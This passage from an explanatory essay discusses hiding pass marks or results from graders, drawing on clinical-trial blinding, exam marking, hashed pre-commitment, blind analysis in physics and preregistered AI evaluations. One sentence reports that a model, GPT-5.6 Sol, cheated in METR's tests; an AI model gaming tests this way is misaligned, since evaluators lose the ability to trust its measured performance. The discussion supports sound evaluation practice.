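The two groups of trials also covered different kinds of medicine. Only one of MetaBLIND's 46 meta-analyses was about surgery. A doctor who has learned a new operation may be more hopeful that it works than someone assessing a pill. If many assessors are neutral and some favour one treatment, the average bias could be small across medicine and large in the trials that Hróbjartsson and colleagues collected. They found no significant link between the bias and how involved the assessor was in the trial, which counts against this explanation, but 21 trials are too few to rule it out.

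The trials with two assessors are better evidence on whether knowledge changes a grader's verdict. *The impact of blinding on trial results* rates the certainty of its evidence from such trials as moderate and that of its evidence from comparisons between trials as low. MetaBLIND is a good reason not to assume that every unblinded assessor is biased, but Moustgaard and colleagues still recommend blinding where feasible.

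### From treatments to pass marks

The 36% doesn't show how much knowing a pass mark would change scores, because the assessors in these trials knew which treatment patients received rather than a pass mark. Knowing the treatment gives an assessor a reason to favour certain patients however well or badly they are doing, whereas a pass mark matters mostly for cases close to it.

A blinded assessor in a clinical trial still has to know what counts as a healed wound. Researchers usually tell assessors the standard but hide which patients the assessors might want to succeed. This resembles New York City's central marking, where teachers knew the pass mark but marked strangers' work, more than it resembles England's withheld pass mark. The trials support hiding whose work is being graded more directly than hiding the threshold.

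They do show that close agreement between graders is little reassurance, because a few verdicts biased in the same direction can change the result. Hróbjartsson and colleagues therefore advise against checking unblinded assessors by having a blinded assessor examine a small sample of patients. If 3% of verdicts are wrong, a sample of 30 patients will contain about one wrong verdict. Checking a sample worked in Gujarat because nearly three in ten of the auditors' readings were false.

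Hiding information can take little effort. When Hróbjartsson and colleagues rated the 21 trials for possible flaws, the raters worked from copies with the relevant results blanked out, so they could not judge a trial more harshly for having unwelcome results.

### The case for telling graders

People who want graders to know the threshold can argue that borderline cases deserve the most care, that nobody can decide whether work passes or fails without a standard, and that the people being graded are entitled to know the rule. All three claims are at least partly true.

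Careful grading matters most near the threshold. If the pass mark is 65, a second reading of a paper on 64 could easily change the result, while a second reading of a paper on 45 almost certainly won't. But graders don't need to know the threshold, because someone else can choose which papers are read again. An administrator could send every paper from 60 to 69 to a second reader without its first mark, and the reader would not know whether it had passed. In New York, second readers knew that a paper had narrowly failed, because only those papers were sent back to them.

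Hiding the pass mark is harder when graders decide how much to examine while grading. An examiner in an oral exam may want to ask a borderline candidate one more question, but cannot tell who is borderline without knowing the pass mark. The exam board could give everyone the same number of questions, which would waste some time on clear passes and clear fails, or set a rule that triggers an extra question for scores just above or just below the pass mark.

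Graders need a standard when they make a single judgement. If they have to call a response "safe" or "unsafe" without definitions of those words, each grader will invent their own. But many scores are totals, and graders can mark each item without knowing the pass mark. A teacher giving the phonics check must know which pronunciations of "groiks" are acceptable, but doesn't need to know how many words the child must read correctly to pass. A single judgement can sometimes be turned into a number too, as when METR suggested that Anthropic's staff give a percentage instead of choosing "unlikely".

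People should be told a rule in advance if they have to act on it. A factory must know the legal limit to decide which filters to buy. A six-year-old cannot aim for a pass mark of 32 words, so little is lost if the government announces it afterwards. A pupil who disputes a grade also needs to know the rule, but only after getting the grade.

When people need to know the rule in advance, publishing it also reveals it to the graders. Gujarat could not have hidden its pollution limits from the auditors, because factories needed to know the limits to comply with them. AI developers likewise cannot hide the capability thresholds they publish as promises about their own behaviour. In these cases, changing who the graders are, who pays them or what they know about each case is more practical than keeping the threshold secret.

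### Telling the person who decides but not the person who scores

When the score is a number, one person can produce it without knowing the pass mark, and another can apply the threshold. The scorer then cannot deliberately raise a 64 to 65 to make it pass, while the second person can still hold the work to a standard and see which scores need extra care.

The person who decides can still influence the result by sending near misses back, choosing a more lenient scorer or moving the threshold after seeing the scores. Separating scoring from deciding helps only if rules limit these choices and the scorers don't know the threshold from elsewhere. Teachers could guess, for example, that the phonics pass mark would be 32. A wrong guess can harm pupils more than knowing the threshold would, as happened in 2012 when teachers marked GCSE English to the January boundaries, which no longer applied.

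A hidden threshold also makes it harder for outsiders to check that nobody moved it. The organisation could fix the mark before scoring begins, save it in a file, and publish the file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. When it releases the file afterwards, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. The file would also need some long random text, because otherwise a teacher could try all 41 possible phonics marks until one produced the published hash. An exam board that adjusts the pass mark after seeing how hard the paper was could not fix a number in advance, but it could fix its method for adjusting the mark.

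### Hiding the result during the analysis

If graders have to know the threshold, an organisation can still hide the result from whoever decides how to calculate it. Particle physicists call this blind analysis, and *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* explains why they need it. A physicist whose result disagrees with accepted theory looks for a mistake, usually finds one, and keeps looking and fixing until the result agrees. Every mistake may be real, but the physicist stops looking at that point, just as New York teachers stopped adding marks once a paper reached 65.

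In an early blind analysis, the physicist Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. According to *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, he left one angle in his apparatus unmeasured until he had finished the analysis and was ready to publish. Software can now hide the result by adding a fixed, secret number to it. Suppose the true result is 1.52 and the secret number is 0.37, so the physicist sees 1.89. If a temperature correction changes this to 1.86, the physicist learns that the correction lowers the result by 0.03, but not whether it brings the result closer to the value that theory predicts.

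*Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) explains that before revealing the result, the whole group must agree to accept it without changing any step. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) allows an exception when it would be stupid not to make a change, for example if every sign of dark matter turned up at midnight on the same weekend of each month.

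The same 2016 paper traces the method's use in particle physics to Luis Alvarez. He noticed that a group's claimed discovery of free quarks depended on several corrections and on choices about which data to accept. He suggested a blind analysis, and the group published no more results on free quarks. This is only one case, so it doesn't show how often blind analysis changes a result.

*Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) questions some of the historical evidence of bias. Accepted values of some physical quantities have jumped suddenly, but the jumps came with large improvements in accuracy, so new techniques may explain them. The paper also warns that hiding results can make errors harder to find. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions change an AI model's measured safety, describes an error that was found by looking at results. The researchers read the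 model's responses beside their scores and discovered a scoring bug that had created a false gap of 48 percentage points.

Researchers doing a blind analysis could still make this kind of check by reading individual responses and scores while the totals for each model stay hidden. This might even catch more bugs, because researchers who see the totals tend to question a false gap of 48 points but may overlook a bug that produces the total they expected.

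An AI developer could use the same method to choose between scoring rules. If a model sometimes cheats, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests, the developer could examine the cheating attempts and choose how to count them before anyone calculates the total.

### Writing down the sample size and re-scoring rules

Hiding the result does not stop someone from testing too little or repeating a test until it passes. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) concerns tests in which people or software try to provoke harmful behaviour. It recommends that, before deciding whether to deploy a model, developers register the types and rates of harm they want to be able to detect, how they will choose the test cases and how they will make the decision.

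The number of attempts a developer needs depends on the rate it wants to detect, and the calculation is the same one an auditor uses to choose how many dollars to sample. The developer needs 299 attempts to have at least a 95% chance of seeing a problem that occurs 1% of the time. If it stops after 100 clean attempts, it can rule out only rates above about 3%, and readers can see that it stopped early if the plan specified 299.

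*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes more broadly that evaluators publicly register their hypotheses, methods and decision criteria after building a test but before running it, and record any departures from the plan. Both documents are researchers' proposals, not official requirements.

Some AI researchers already set pass marks in advance. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) tested rules for letting a model stop reasoning once its answer seems settled. The researchers fixed three standards for an acceptable rule and recorded a hash of their plan before the final test. No rule met the strictest standard, and they reported this instead of relaxing the standard. They kept the plan in their own files rather than with an outside registry, so readers have to rely more on their word about when they wrote it.

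*Safety Under Scaffolding* registered its hypotheses, scoring guides and statistical models with an outside registry before data collection. It later changed the main statistical method and reused 600 test items in a second phase that was supposed to have new ones. The paper discloses both changes, so readers can judge whether they matter.

*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) combines a written plan with hidden results. It sets out a protocol for checking claims that an AI research agent has improved on existing work. The plan fixes when the agent must stop and how to select its final entry, and the evaluator reveals the final scores only after that selection. The entry passes this part of the check if

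lower confidence bound of (new score − old score) ≥ smallest useful gain

Suppose the new score is 0.08 higher than the old one, the lower bound on that gain is 0.03, and the smallest useful gain is 0.05. The entry fails because the true gain could plausibly be below 0.05, even though the best estimate is above it.

The protocol also counts every audit that someone starts, including those they abandon. If a useless entry has a 5% chance of passing each audit, it has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. Limiting the chance to 0.5% per audit keeps the overall chance below 5%. Graders who re-score work need a similar limit, or they can keep asking for another opinion until they get the one they want.

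But a rule written in advance can still be unfair, and New York's requirement to re-mark near misses was an example. A better rule would also re-mark narrow passes, hide the first mark from the second reader, and use the average of the two marks even when that turns a pass into a fail.
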